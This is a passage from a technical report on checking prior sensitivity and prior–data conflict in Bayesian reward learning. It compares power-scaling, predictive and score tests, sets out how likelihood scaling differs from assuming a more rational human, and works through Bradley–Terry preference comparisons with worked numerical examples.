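An ordinary prior can easily come close to triggering a warning. *bayprior* (Penn, 2026) describes an R package that checks priors for medical trials. In one demonstration, the prior for a response rate has mean 0.35 and standard deviation 0.10, and 18 of 40 patients respond. The package finds no conflict, with a p-value of 0.43. Under its normal approximation, s is 0.38 and z is 0.79, so the formula gives a shift of 0.26.

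### How much the posterior narrows

Scaling also changes the posterior's spread. Doubling the prior's precision narrows the posterior a lot if the prior supplies most of the precision, and hardly at all if it supplies little. Differentiating the posterior standard deviation gives a narrowing per doubling of 0.347 × s for the prior and 0.347 × (1 − s) for the likelihood. Neither depends on z, so the posterior can look sensitive to the prior or the likelihood even when the two agree.

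Three invented cases, all with a prior mean of 0 for the weight a robot's owner gives to care, show what this does to the diagnosis:

| | Equal widths | Tight prior | Wide prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Feedback: mean, standard deviation | 0.7, 0.5 | 2, 0.5 | 2, 0.02 |
| Posterior mean | 0.35 | 0.003 | 1.997 |
| z | 0.99 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Shift of the mean, either scaling | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
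| Narrowing, prior scaled | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.001 |
| Narrowing, likelihood scaled | 0.17 | 0.001 | 0.35 |
| Diagnosis | Possible conflict | Weak likelihood | Data dominate |

The only case that gets the conflict label is the one with an unremarkable disagreement. The other two have a z of 4.

For the wide prior this does little harm. The prior was badly wrong, but the feedback outweighed it, and the posterior mean of 1.997 is almost exactly what the owner's answers imply. The tight prior is a real problem, because the designer was nearly certain that the owner doesn't value care, so the posterior stayed at 0.003 even though the owner's answers put the weight at 2. The designer may read the label "weak likelihood" and blame the answers, although they were good enough to place the weight within about 0.5.

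The test can also give a misleading label when the prior and the data agree. If they have equal shares and the same mean, the posterior mean doesn't move and each scaling narrows the posterior by 17 per cent, which is below the threshold, so the test flags neither. Here both are informative and happen to agree, but Kallioinen and colleagues link that result to a prior and a likelihood that are both uninformative.

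### Why a single best estimate can't separate the cases

Many methods report only the most probable reward function, known as the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate. Suppose the prior has exponent α and the likelihood has exponent λ. The MAP estimate is the θ that maximises

α log p(θ) + λ log p(D | θ)

Dividing the expression by λ doesn't change where it is largest, so the estimate depends only on the ratio α/λ. Doubling the prior's exponent therefore has the same effect on the estimate as halving the likelihood's. This proof, also original to this report, doesn't require the distributions to be normal.

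The two sensitivities of a MAP estimate are therefore one number with opposite signs, while the diagnosis needs two. Take two normal models with the same gap between prior mean and data, one with a prior share of 0.2 and the other with 0.8. In both, the estimate moves by 11 per cent of the gap per doubling. The data supply most of the information in one model and the prior supplies most of it in the other. Only the narrowing tells them apart, and a point estimate has no spread to narrow. (Neural reward models are usually trained to a single estimate, so they inherit the problem.)

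### Asking whether the data are surprising

An older family of tests checks whether the data are surprising under the prior, rather than how far the posterior moves. George Box proposed this in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). Together, the prior and the likelihood give the probability of each possible data set before any data are observed. Box's check adds up the probabilities of all data sets no more probable than the observed one, and a small total counts against the model.

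*An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (Box, 1982) works through an example with ten yes-or-no trials and a beta(4, 16) prior on the success rate, which has a mean of 0.2. Three successes give a total probability of 0.42, so there is no reason to doubt the prior. Eight successes give 0.0013. In an original calculation for the same example, power-scaling the prior after eight successes gives a shift of about 1.1 posterior standard deviations, so both methods indicate a conflict. After three successes the shift is still 0.36, though part of it arises because power-scaling concentrates a beta prior around its peak, at 0.17, rather than its mean.

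Box then makes the prior extremely sharp around 0.2. The posterior equals the prior whatever the data are, but the check becomes an ordinary significance test of a rate of 0.2. Eight successes in ten would have a probability of about 0.00008, yet scaling the likelihood would barely change the posterior. As Box explains, estimation adds the precisions of the prior and the data, so a very precise prior outweighs the data. The check adds their variances, so a very precise prior adds almost nothing to the expected gap and makes a large gap harder to explain.

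His other example is a published regression in which Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard used a penalty to keep the coefficients small. Such a penalty is equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero, although nobody had thought of this one as a statement of belief. The strength they chose failed Box's check, with a probability below 0.01.

Box's general check also reacts to faults in the likelihood. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, separate these faults from conflicts with the prior by first testing whether any parameter value could plausibly have produced the data, and checking the prior only if the model passes. They base the prior check on a minimal sufficient statistic, the shortest summary of the data that still determines the likelihood, because the rest of the data has no bearing on the prior. For normal data with a known spread, this summary is the sample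 mean, and their p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as z. Power-scaling uses the same z, multiplied by 0.693 × √(s(1 − s)).

That multiplication discards some information about how surprising the data are, but it adds information about consequences. As data accumulate, Evans and Moshonov's p-value settles at a value that reflects how far the truth lies in the prior's tail, so it can stay small even after the prior stops affecting the answer. They check separately whether a conflict can be ignored, by comparing the posterior with one from a noninformative prior. In one of their examples, the prior is beta(5, 20) and nine of ten trials succeed, which gives a p-value of 0.000117. Their formula limits the difference between the most probable success rates under this prior and a uniform one to 23/(23 + n) after n trials, so guaranteeing a difference of no more than 0.01 would take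 2,277 trials.

Predictive tests also depend on data that could have occurred but didn't. Suppose a designer puts a uniform prior on the chance that a person says yes, and the person says no nineteen times and yes once. Evans and Moshonov's p-value is 1 if the designer planned to ask exactly twenty questions, and 0.05 if the plan was to stop at the first yes. The posterior is the same under both plans, and power-scaling shows zero prior sensitivity. Evans and Moshonov argue that the uniform prior is unsuitable under the stopping rule, because the prior allows for a person who never says yes and the model doesn't. Someone who wants inferences to depend only on the answers received may see this dependence on the stopping rule as a flaw in predictive tests.

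Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*, measure how much the data changed the analyst's beliefs. Informative data are supposed to change beliefs, so a change counts as a possible conflict only if it is unusually large compared with the changes the prior predicts. In the normal case, the amount of change depends on the data only through the size of z, so the p-value is the same as Evans and Moshonov's. An advantage of the method is that its result doesn't depend on which minimal sufficient statistic the analyst picks. It also works for a single quantity of interest, so a designer could test the prior on one reward weight.

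In a normal model, power-scaling can sometimes recover z as well. The prior share s is the posterior variance divided by the prior variance, and dividing the shift by 0.693 × √(s(1 − s)) gives z. For the wide prior in the table of three cases, this would recover the z of 4 that the diagnosis missed. It fails for the tight prior because 1 − s is 0.0016, which is too small to estimate from a few thousand posterior draws.

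### The score test

*Using Prior Expansions for Prior-Data Conflict Checking* (Nott, Seah and colleagues, 2021) presents a test that is closer to power-scaling. It embeds the prior in a larger family with an extra parameter, and calculates how quickly the probability of the observed data would change if that parameter moved. This rate, called a score, signals a conflict when it is extreme compared with what the prior predicts. The choice of family gives a clue to the nature of the conflict. For example, a family that moves the prior's mean tests whether the prior is in the wrong place.

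The extra parameter can be the power α itself. Yang, Nott and Presanis (2025), in *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies*, point out this link with power-scaling. For a normal prior and likelihood, the score works out (by another original derivation) as

score = ½ × (1 − s) × (1 − z²)

When z is above 1, the score is negative, which means that a slightly weaker prior would have predicted the data better. A tight prior makes the score small through the factor 1 − s, but the same factor shrinks every score the prior predicts. It therefore cancels in the comparison, and the p-value depends only on z. The score test strengthens and weakens the prior in the same way as power-scaling, but it catches the tight wrong prior because it compares the change with what the prior predicted, whereas power-scaling compares it with the width of the posterior.

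Yang and colleagues adapted the score for models that combine several sources of data. They hold out one source, fit the model to the rest, and test whether the held-out source agrees. In a simulation with five groups of ten observations, they set one group's true mean to 20, while the group means normally varied with a standard deviation of 5. The combined p-value for that group was 0.003, and no other group's was below 0.85. In a model of the 2010/11 influenza season in Britain, the method identified a conflict in the intensive-care data for people aged 15 and over. For a reward learner that uses both comparisons and demonstrations, the same method could test whether each kind of feedback agrees with the rest of the model. Power-scaling the whole likelihood can't do this.

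Their version works poorly for tight priors, however. It takes single draws from the posterior and checks whether each could plausibly have come from the prior. In the normal case, the squared distance of a posterior draw from the prior mean, in units of the prior variance, averages s + (1 − s)z². Draws from the prior average 1. For the tight prior with a z of 4, posterior draws average 1.02, which is too close to 1 to distinguish. For the wide prior, they average about 16. When the prior overwhelms the feedback, posterior draws look just like prior draws, so testing them can't reveal the disagreement.

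### Trying a different prior

All of these tests can pass a prior that agrees with the data, even though it may strongly influence the answer. At z = 0, power-scaling doesn't move the mean and a predictive test detects no conflict. But in the normal case, moving the prior mean by one prior standard deviation moves the posterior mean by √s posterior standard deviations, whatever z is. With equal shares, that is 0.71, so a designer with a different opinion would have reached a noticeably different conclusion from the same feedback. Kallioinen and colleagues suggest adding perturbations that shift a prior's mean, but leave this to future work.

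Sugasawa (2024), in *Prior Sensitivity Analysis without Model Re-fit*, offers a way to try such alternatives. The analyst names another prior, π*, and the method measures the distance between the posterior under π* and the posterior under the original prior, π. One of its measures, the Hellinger distance H, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap:

H² = 1 − E[√(π*/π)] / √E[π*/π]

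Both averages use draws from the original posterior, so the model does not need refitting. In Sugasawa's demonstration, seven observations average exactly 0 and the original prior is very wide and centred on 0. Power-scaling would show almost no prior sensitivity. But replacing the prior with one centred on 2 that carries as much information as the seven observations would move the posterior mean from 0 to 1, and the Hellinger distance between the two posteriors would be 0.84 (this report's own calculation for this alternative prior).

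This approach can also test a uniform prior, which power-scaling leaves unchanged, by comparing it with any prior on the same range. But the analyst has to decide which alternatives are reasonable, and a large distance doesn't show which prior the data support. Sugasawa says the method avoids the importance sampling that power-scaling relies on, but the ratio π*/π is the same kind of weight and causes similar problems. If the alternative is wider than the original, a few draws can dominate the averages, and Sugasawa advises starting from the wider prior. A designer who started with the tight prior on care would have almost no draws near 2, and so could not reweight them to estimate the posterior under a wider prior.

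## Is scaling the likelihood the same as assuming a more rational human?

Usually it isn't. Doubling the exponent α on the likelihood and doubling the rationality coefficient β both sound like ways of trusting the feedback more, and the formulas look alike. For a person who chooses option c, they are

Raising the likelihood to the power α: exp(αβ r(c)) / [Σ exp(β r(c′))]^α

Multiplying β by α: exp(αβ r(c)) / Σ exp(αβ r(c′))

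The numerators are identical, but the sums in the denominators differ. Those sums depend on the reward function, so they don't cancel when we use Bayes' rule to compare two candidates. Raising β changes the assumption about how the person produced each answer, while power-scaling keeps that assumption and acts like repeating the same feedback α times.

### One answer, strengthened in two ways

Suppose a person says once that they prefer A to B. Three candidate reward functions start with equal probability, and β is 1. Strong gives A a lead of 3, Mild gives it a lead of 1, and Opposed gives it a lead of −1, so that B is better. (This example and the other worked numbers and derivations in this section are original.)

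| Candidate | Lead of A | Posterior | After doubling α | After doubling β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Mild | 1 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Opposed | −1 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Doubling either α or β reduces support for Opposed by about the same amount. But doubling α raises the odds of Strong over Mild from 1.30 to 1.70, while doubling β lowers them to 1.13.

At β = 1, a person would choose A 95 per cent of the time under Strong and 73 per cent of the time under Mild, so choosing A is some evidence for Strong. At β = 2, the figures are 99.8 and 88 per cent, so the choice barely distinguishes the two. A more reliable person's choice is better evidence of which option they value more, but it can be worse evidence of how much more they value it.

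The two scalings are exactly related. If the person answered the same question twice, with independent mistakes, the probability that both answers were A would be the original probability squared, which is the likelihood with α = 2. The probability that both were A, given that they agreed, is the likelihood with β doubled. The two scalings therefore differ in whether the agreement itself counts as evidence. Two answers would agree 91 per cent of the time under Strong and 61 per cent of the time under Mild, so agreement favours Strong by a factor of 1.50. Multiplying this by the factor of 1.13 from doubling β gives the factor of 1.70 from setting α = 2.

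This matters for real data sets because people who collect feedback often throw out disagreements. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) infers reward weights from pairwise choices to personalise language models. Its simulated users judge each pair of outputs twice, once in each order, and it keeps only the choices that agree. If the two judgements were independent and followed the usual choice model, the remaining answers would look like those of a judge with twice the β. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues, 2022) describes Laurence Aitchison's related argument about image labels, which leads to a power of the likelihood rather than a larger β. When H labellers must all agree before an image enters the data set, the likelihood of a label is its ordinary probability raised to the power H.

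### Very large values

As α grows, the posterior concentrates on the candidate that fits the feedback best, which here is Strong. The probability of every other candidate approaches zero, even if it fits almost as well.

Jeon and colleagues point out that as β grows, the choice becomes a constraint on the reward function, which must rate the chosen option at least as high as every alternative. Strong and Mild both satisfy this, so their posterior probabilities end up at 0.5 each, and Opposed ends up at 0. The posterior is then the prior restricted to reward functions that rank A first. Ties are a partial exception, because a candidate that scores two options equally gives either answer a probability of one half, whatever β is.

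In the earlier example of the careful robot, doubling α raises Careful's probability after the three trade-off questions from 0.90 to 0.98, while doubling β raises it only to 0.927. A large enough α would bring it to 1, but no value of β can bring it above 0.930, because Balanced is indifferent on all three questions.

The answers can't all act as constraints if they contradict each other, because any candidate that ranks one option above the other will violate some of them. A very large β instead favours the candidates under which the person's mistakes lose the least value. If someone picks A eight times and B twice, these are the candidates that give A and B nearly equal value.

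### When the two scalings agree

The two scalings agree almost exactly when the options are close in value, because the person is then nearly guessing and the log likelihood is close to a straight line in β. If the three leads were a tenth as large, doubling α and doubling β would give posteriors within half a percentage point of each other.

The two also agree for some feedback that isn't a choice. Suppose a person rates each behaviour with a number, and the model adds normal noise of known size. Power-scaling a normal likelihood changes only its variance, as *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) notes, so a higher α is the same as assuming less noise. In *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) scaled the prior and likelihood together. They found that for one kind of regression this always matches an ordinary posterior under a modified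 prior, but found no direct equivalence for classification, which has the same mathematical form as choosing between options.

The exception most relevant to learned values comes from Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*. They treat the reward function that a designer wrote, the proxy reward, as evidence about the one the designer wanted. In their full model, β measures how good the designer is at choosing a proxy. Computing the normalising sum means solving a planning problem for every proxy the designer could have written, so they also offer an approximation based on maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning:

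likelihood ≈ [exp(θ · φ̃) / ∫ exp(θ · φ(ξ)) dξ]^β

Here φ̃ denotes the average features of the behaviour that the proxy produces in the training environment, and the integral runs over all possible behaviours. β is an exponent on the whole likelihood, so doubling β is the same as doubling α. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that the robot acts as if it had received β demonstrations of the proxy's behaviour.

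The approximation therefore changes what a large β means. In the full model, a large β keeps every reward function for which the proxy was the best available choice, while in the approximation it keeps only the reward functions that best fit the pretended demonstrations. If the training environment had two routes with the leads in the table, and the proxy made the robot take route A, doubling β would give the values in the α column (0.60, 0.35 and 0.05). Anyone reporting sensitivity to β should check which formula the code uses.

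### β has no meaning until θ has a size

In the choice model, β and θ appear only as a product. Multiplying every weight in θ by c and dividing β by c leaves all choice probabilities unchanged, so we can't tell from choices alone whether a person is consistent with mild preferences or erratic with strong ones.

For example, suppose a person picks A over B in eight of ten choices, and the prior on A's lead is flat. At β = 1, the best estimate of the lead is 1.39, with a standard error of 0.79. Doubling α leaves the estimate at 1.39 and cuts the error to 0.56, as ten more answers in the same proportions would. Doubling β instead halves the original estimate and error, to 0.69 and 0.40. This only changes the units of the lead, so the evidence that A is better than B is as strong as before.

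The size of θ has to be set some other way. Shen and colleagues require the weights to be non-negative and add up to one, and they infer the weights together with a temperature, 1/β. They also rescale each comparison so that the lead can't exceed 1. With that limit, the common default of β = 1 would mean that people never pick the better output more than 73 per cent of the time. The same default could imply near-perfect choices in a model where leads run into the tens.

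When the prior also sets the size of θ, changing β partly amounts to changing the prior. Suppose each weight has a normal prior centred on zero, which is a common choice. Doubling β gives the same posterior as doubling the prior's standard deviation instead, except that every weight is half as large. Doubling the standard deviation is the same as raising the prior to the power ¼. Halving all the weights doesn't change which plans score best, so with this prior, assuming a more rational human has the same effect on the robot's ranking of plans as weakening the prior.

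Data from several people reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it. *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata et al., 2024) shows that if everyone shares the same values, their choices reveal the ratios between their rationality coefficients without any calibration data, but not the overall level. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) considers people with different values, and divides each person's learned weights by an estimate of that person's β. If the estimate is off by 10 per cent, every inferred difference in value is off by about 10 per cent too. The division also works only if something other than the choices fixes the size of θ.

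### What a wrong β does

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) measured how much getting β wrong worsens reward learning. Their main simulations used a ten-by-ten grid with tiles of four colours, where a reward function assigns a value to each colour. They fixed the size of θ by giving every reward vector a length of one, and used 1,000 candidate vectors so they could compute the posterior exactly.

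To estimate β, they added a calibration stage in which the person gave feedback according to a reward function the robot already knew. They used four such reward functions with five queries each, and chose the β that made the answers most probable. The robot then received five more pieces of feedback about an unknown reward function. The feedback was demonstrations, comparisons, or decisions about when to stop the robot.

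The fitted β performed about as well as the true one. The default of β = 1 led to much worse behaviour when the simulated people were noisier than it implied, so that the robot overestimated their rationality. When they were more consistent than the default implied, the robot lost little reward, although its estimates of the weights were less accurate. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a low β when a good estimate isn't available.

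They give three propositions to explain the asymmetry. If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward function is among the best-fitting ones at any finite β, so assuming a low β doesn't lead the robot to favor a wrong one over it. If the person does make a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. For example, with two options and a mistake that costs 2 units of reward, the probability of the mistake under the true reward function is 0.12 at β = 1 and about two in a billion at β = 10. Finally, the robot becomes more confident as the assumed β rises, so overestimating β makes it overconfident in what it infers from the person's mistakes.

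The claim about confidence holds less generally than the other two. The proof compares β = 0 with the limit of very large β, but confidence can fall as β increases between them. If Strong and Mild were the only candidates, Strong's probability would rise from 0.50 at β = 0 to 0.57 near β = 0.7, then fall back towards 0.50, so beyond that peak, assuming a more rational human makes the robot less certain.

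Whether underestimating β does little harm also depends on the prior. Ghosal and colleagues assume a uniform prior when they argue that a low β is still optimal for a perfectly rational person. A low β gives an informative prior more influence. If the prior gave Opposed a probability of 0.8 and split the rest equally, one answer in favour of A would lower that probability to 0.56 at β = 1, but only to 0.78 at β = 0.1. A designer who lowers β to be safe may end up with values that come mostly from the prior.

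Bajgar and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in 2026. They simulated experts at four levels of rationality β, from random to optimal, and ran their method on each expert with each of the four β values, using 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. With little data, the method did best when it assumed a β below the true one. Both the amount of data and the size of the error in β affected the results. They leave inferring β from the demonstrations to future work.

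β also affects which questions are worth asking. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations give more information than comparisons when people are highly rational, and less when they are noisy. Someone giving a demonstration can drift into any of a large number of uninformative behaviours, while a comparison can leave those out. In a study with seven people, the demonstration controls were deliberately slippery, and fitting β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations. It made no real difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The largest gain came when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request. Seven people is a small sample, and calibration assumes that people can act on a reward function somebody has just handed them.

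Other researchers infer β together with θ. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy et al., 2020) does this to detect when none of the robot's candidate objectives explains what a person is doing.

### A low β is not a low weight

Some recent work varies β from one answer to the next. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to judge whether each preference reflects a cognitive bias, such as anchoring on an early piece of information, and lower β when it probably does. They trained a language model on simulated preferences in which the biased answer won three times out of four. It chose the correct answer 67.6 per cent of the time on their larger test set, up from 42.4 per cent before training. With a fixed β of 0.1, 0.5,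 0.9 or 1.0, accuracy fell to about 1.7 per cent.

A neural network can cancel a fixed β by scaling all its rewards up or down, so changing β probably did little more than change the units of the reward. That would explain why the fixed values all failed alike. Rescaling the rewards can't cancel a β that varies between answers.

Horter and colleagues' description of lowering β as "downweighting" an answer is only partly right under the formula they give. Suppose a reward model already scores the preferred response 3 higher than the other. At β = 1, the slope of the log likelihood, which measures how strongly the answer pushes that lead up, is 0.047. Giving the answer a weight of 0.1, which is power-scaling applied to one answer, cuts the slope to 0.005. Setting β to 0.1 cuts it only to 0.043, because a person this erratic would reliably choose the response only if its lead were large. If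 the reward model instead scores the preferred response 3 lower than the other, setting β to 0.1 cuts the slope much more, from 0.95 to 0.06.

### Running both checks

Power-scaling the likelihood shows how the inferred values would change with more or less feedback of the same kind, while changing β shows how they would change if the person were more or less consistent than the model assumes. A designer needs to know both, because the amount of feedback is known but β is often a default that nobody has measured.

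The β check can reuse the posterior draws in the same way as the α check. Moving from β to β′ gives each draw a weight of p(D | θ, β′) / p(D | θ, β), while the size of θ stays fixed. There is a slope formula too:

slope of the mean of θ per doubling of β = ln 2 × Cov(β × ∂ log p(D | θ) / ∂β, θ)

For a comparison, the term before the comma is β times the lead of the chosen option, times the probability that the person would have chosen the other one. Applied to the probabilities of the three candidates, the formulas give:

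| Candidate | Slope per doubling of α | Slope per doubling of β |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.092 | 0.025 |
| Mild | 0.002 | 0.052 |
| Opposed | −0.095 | −0.076 |

Mild's probability rises more than any other candidate's when β is higher, but someone who checked only α would conclude that it hardly depends on the feedback model.

Small steps up or down can fail to reveal that β is far too high. Suppose the prior is 0.2 for Strong, 0.5 for Mild and 0.3 for Opposed, and the designer assumes β = 10. One answer in favour of A almost eliminates Opposed. The likelihood is nearly the same for the two remaining candidates, so the slopes for α and β are both close to zero, while scaling the prior moves Strong's probability by 0.13 per doubling. Kallioinen and colleagues would read that pattern as a weak likelihood, even though the answer almost ruled out a candidate that started at 0.3. Lowering β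 to 1 raises Opposed's probability back to 0.13. The β check should therefore cover the whole range that calibration leaves plausible, and the designer will have to refit the model wherever the existing draws contain too few of the candidates that regain probability.

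## What does the test show when people compare two options?

People can say which of two options they prefer with little effort, and these comparisons are one of the most common kinds of feedback in reward learning. The Bradley–Terry model (1952) gives each option a positive strength λ, and A beats B with probability λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B). *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) shows that if each strength is the exponential of a reward, this probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

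P(A preferred) = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, that difference is θ · ψ, where ψ is the features of A minus the features of B. The log-odds of choosing A are then

log [P(A) / P(B)] = θ · ψ

This is a logistic regression. The predictors are the feature differences, the coefficients are the reward weights, and there is no intercept, because an intercept would mean that the person favours whichever option comes first. (β is 1 throughout, and the worked numbers below are original calculations.)

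Results about logistic regression therefore apply to comparisons. For example, one comparison adds P(A) × P(B) × ψ² to the precision of a single weight. With ψ = 1, that is 0.25 if the person is equally likely to choose either option, but only about 0.05 if they would choose A 95 per cent of the time, so easy questions reveal little about the size of a weight. If some set of weights predicts every answer correctly, the data are completely separated, as in the banknote study, and the likelihood has no peak.

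### Priors in robotics

Much of the Bayesian work on comparisons comes from robotics. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that generates pairs of driving manoeuvres, asks people which they prefer, and updates a distribution over the weights after each answer. The system picks each question to eliminate as much of the remaining space of weights as it can. Later researchers mostly changed how the system picks questions. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021) collects many of these methods in one software library.

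The usual prior is uniform over the unit ball, the set of all weight vectors of length 1 or less. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) calls it a natural choice for someone with no information. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) justifies the limit on length by noting that multiplying all the weights by a positive constant leaves the person's true preferences unchanged. That is correct for a person who never makes mistakes. Under the noisy-choice model, the limit also restricts how consistent the person can be, because the length of θ can't be identified separately from β.

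A uniform prior over a ball constrains each weight more tightly as the number of features grows. With k features, the prior standard deviation of each weight is 1/√(k + 2), which is 0.58 for one feature and 0.32 for eight. Adding seven irrelevant features to a one-feature model therefore nearly halves the prior spread of the first weight. Power-scaling can't detect this effect because it leaves a uniform prior unchanged.

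Other priors are easier to check. Palan and colleagues build one from demonstrations, which narrows the range of plausible rewards before the comparisons begin. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) extends this approach with a normal prior over the feature weights. The prior keeps what the demonstrations revealed about well-covered features, is flat for features the person neglected, and concentrates near zero for features that a language model classifies as irrelevant. In simulated tasks with a robot arm, this prior recovered 13.0 per cent more reward than the standard method after five questions, and 11.3 per cent more after ten. Power-scaling could test the parts based on the demonstrations and the language model's classifications, but not the flat part.

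To make sampling faster, Bıyık and colleagues also simplify the likelihood, replacing the Bradley–Terry probability of the chosen option with min(1, exp(θ · ψ)), where ψ is now the chosen option's features minus the other's. This equals 1 for every θ that favours the chosen option, so a slight preference and an overwhelming one explain the choice equally well. If a person chose A in 70 of 100 identical questions, the simplified likelihood would peak at θ = 0, while the exact one would peak at θ = 0.85. The error is probably much smaller in practice, because robots rarely ask the same question a hundred times, but the simplification still discards most of the information about how strong a preference is.

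### Three cases with one weight

Suppose A has one more unit of some feature than B, and θ is the weight on that feature.

In the first case, a person answers 100 such questions and picks A 70 times. The best-fitting θ is log(70/30) = 0.85, with a standard error of 0.22. The prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

In the second case, the answers are the same, but the designer was fairly sure that the person dislikes the feature. The prior has mean −1 and standard deviation 0.3. If the person's value were at that mean, they would choose A only 27 per cent of the time.

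In the third case, the person picks A on all ten questions, so the likelihood is P(A)¹⁰, which keeps rising as θ grows. The table gives results for two priors, both with mean 0. The sensitivities come from numerical integration over the range that 4,000 posterior draws would typically cover, and the threshold is 0.05.

| Answers | Prior mean, standard deviation | Posterior mean, standard deviation | Prior sensitivity | Likelihood sensitivity | Diagnosis |
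|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 0, 1 | 0.82, 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.09 | Data dominate |
| 70 of 100 | −1, 0.3 | 0.25, 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.38 | Possible conflict |
| 10 of 10 | 0, 1 | 1.71, 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.17 | Possible conflict |
| 10 of 10 | 0, 2 | 2.98, 1.14 | 0.21 | 0.11 | Possible conflict |

The first two diagnoses are right. In the second case, the gap between the prior mean and the data is five times what the prior and the noise together predict. The posterior mean of 0.25 implies the person picks A 56 per cent of the time, which matches neither the designer's belief nor the answers.

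The diagnosis for the unanimous answers is misleading, especially with the wider prior. Under that prior, ten out of ten and none out of ten are the most likely results, at 11.5 per cent each. A predictive test like Box's would give ten out of ten a p-value of 1. Even with the narrower prior the p-value is 0.06, so the result is only mildly surprising. Power-scaling still indicates a possible conflict because only the prior limits θ, as with two of the banknote measurements. Strengthening either the prior or the likelihood therefore moves the posterior a long way, even though the prior and the data don't disagree.

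Widening the prior distinguishes the two cases. In the second case, doubling the prior's standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.6 and then to 1.2 moves the most probable θ from 0.25 to 0.64 and then to 0.79, approaching the 0.85 that the answers support. With the unanimous answers, standard deviations of 1, 2 and 4 give a most probable θ of 1.63, 2.65 and 3.74, and the value keeps rising without limit as the prior widens.

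### Direction without strength

Ten unanimous answers show that the person prefers more of the feature. Whichever prior the designer chose, the probability that θ is positive is above 99 per cent, and scaling the narrower prior changes that probability by only about 0.3 percentage points per doubling. The answers give less information about how strong the preference is. They are 14 times as probable at θ = 3 as at θ = 1, but only 1.5 times as probable at θ = 5 as at θ = 3, so they make a weak preference unlikely without ruling out a very strong one.

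More unanimous answers reduce the prior's influence slowly. After a hundred of them, the most probable θ is still 3.4 with a prior standard deviation of 1 and 4.5 with a standard deviation of 2. A single disagreement reduces the prior's influence more, because it gives the likelihood a peak. With ten choices of A and one of B, that peak is at θ = log(10/1), or about 2.3.

If plans differed only in care, the robot would need only the sign of the weight on care, because any positive weight leads to the most careful plan available. The size of the weight matters once the robot has to trade one feature for another. Suppose a robot's owner picks the more careful option in 10 out of 10 questions that vary only in care, and the faster option in 70 out of 100 questions that vary only in speed. The robot must then choose between a plan that is one unit more careful and a plan that is 2.5 units faster.

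| Prior standard deviation on both weights | Value of the extra care | Value of the extra speed | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.71 | 2.04 | The faster plan |
| 2 | 2.98 | 2.12 | The more careful plan |

The owner's answers are the same in both rows, so the designer's prior determines which plan the robot follows. Neither prior is obviously unreasonable. A direct question about trading care for speed would help more than ten more questions about care alone.

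Merker and colleagues found a similar problem. In one condition, the robot told a simulated person which neglected features to focus on, and the person then ignored all the others when answering. The robot learned quickly about those features, but when only one feature had been neglected, its performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. As the weights on the neglected features grew, the limit on the total length of θ forced the other weights to shrink, and the answers contained no information about how to balance the two groups. One participant in their 12-person user study also wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the feature the robot had named.

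The problem remains with a uniform prior, but power-scaling the prior does not reveal it. If a single weight has a uniform prior between −1 and 1, then after ten unanimous answers the posterior density is highest at the upper limit, and the posterior mean is 0.73. If the designer had set the limits at −2 and 2, the mean would be 1.56. The prior sensitivity is zero in both cases.

Unanimous data are probably normal in robotics, where people answer few questions about many features. A counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the chance that some set of weights explains random answers perfectly. With eight features and ten questions in general position, it is 98 per cent. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would almost always look perfectly consistent, and the prior would have to set the length of θ. (Merker and colleagues' simulated tasks have eight features, including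 the irrelevant ones, and their participants answered ten questions per task.)

Some methods avoid a prior but have to set the size of the weights some other way. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) fits weights to noiseless preferences with a linear program that requires the chosen option to win by a margin of 0.0001. With a different margin, weights of a different size would fit the same answers, so their size gives no information about the person.

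### The same problem in language models

Unanimous answers cause trouble outside Bayesian inference too. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a language model on pairs of responses without fitting a separate reward model. It treats the logarithm of how much more probable a response has become, compared with a reference model, as that response's reward, multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient comes from a penalty on moving away from the reference model. (DPO papers call it β, but it isn't the rationality coefficient.)

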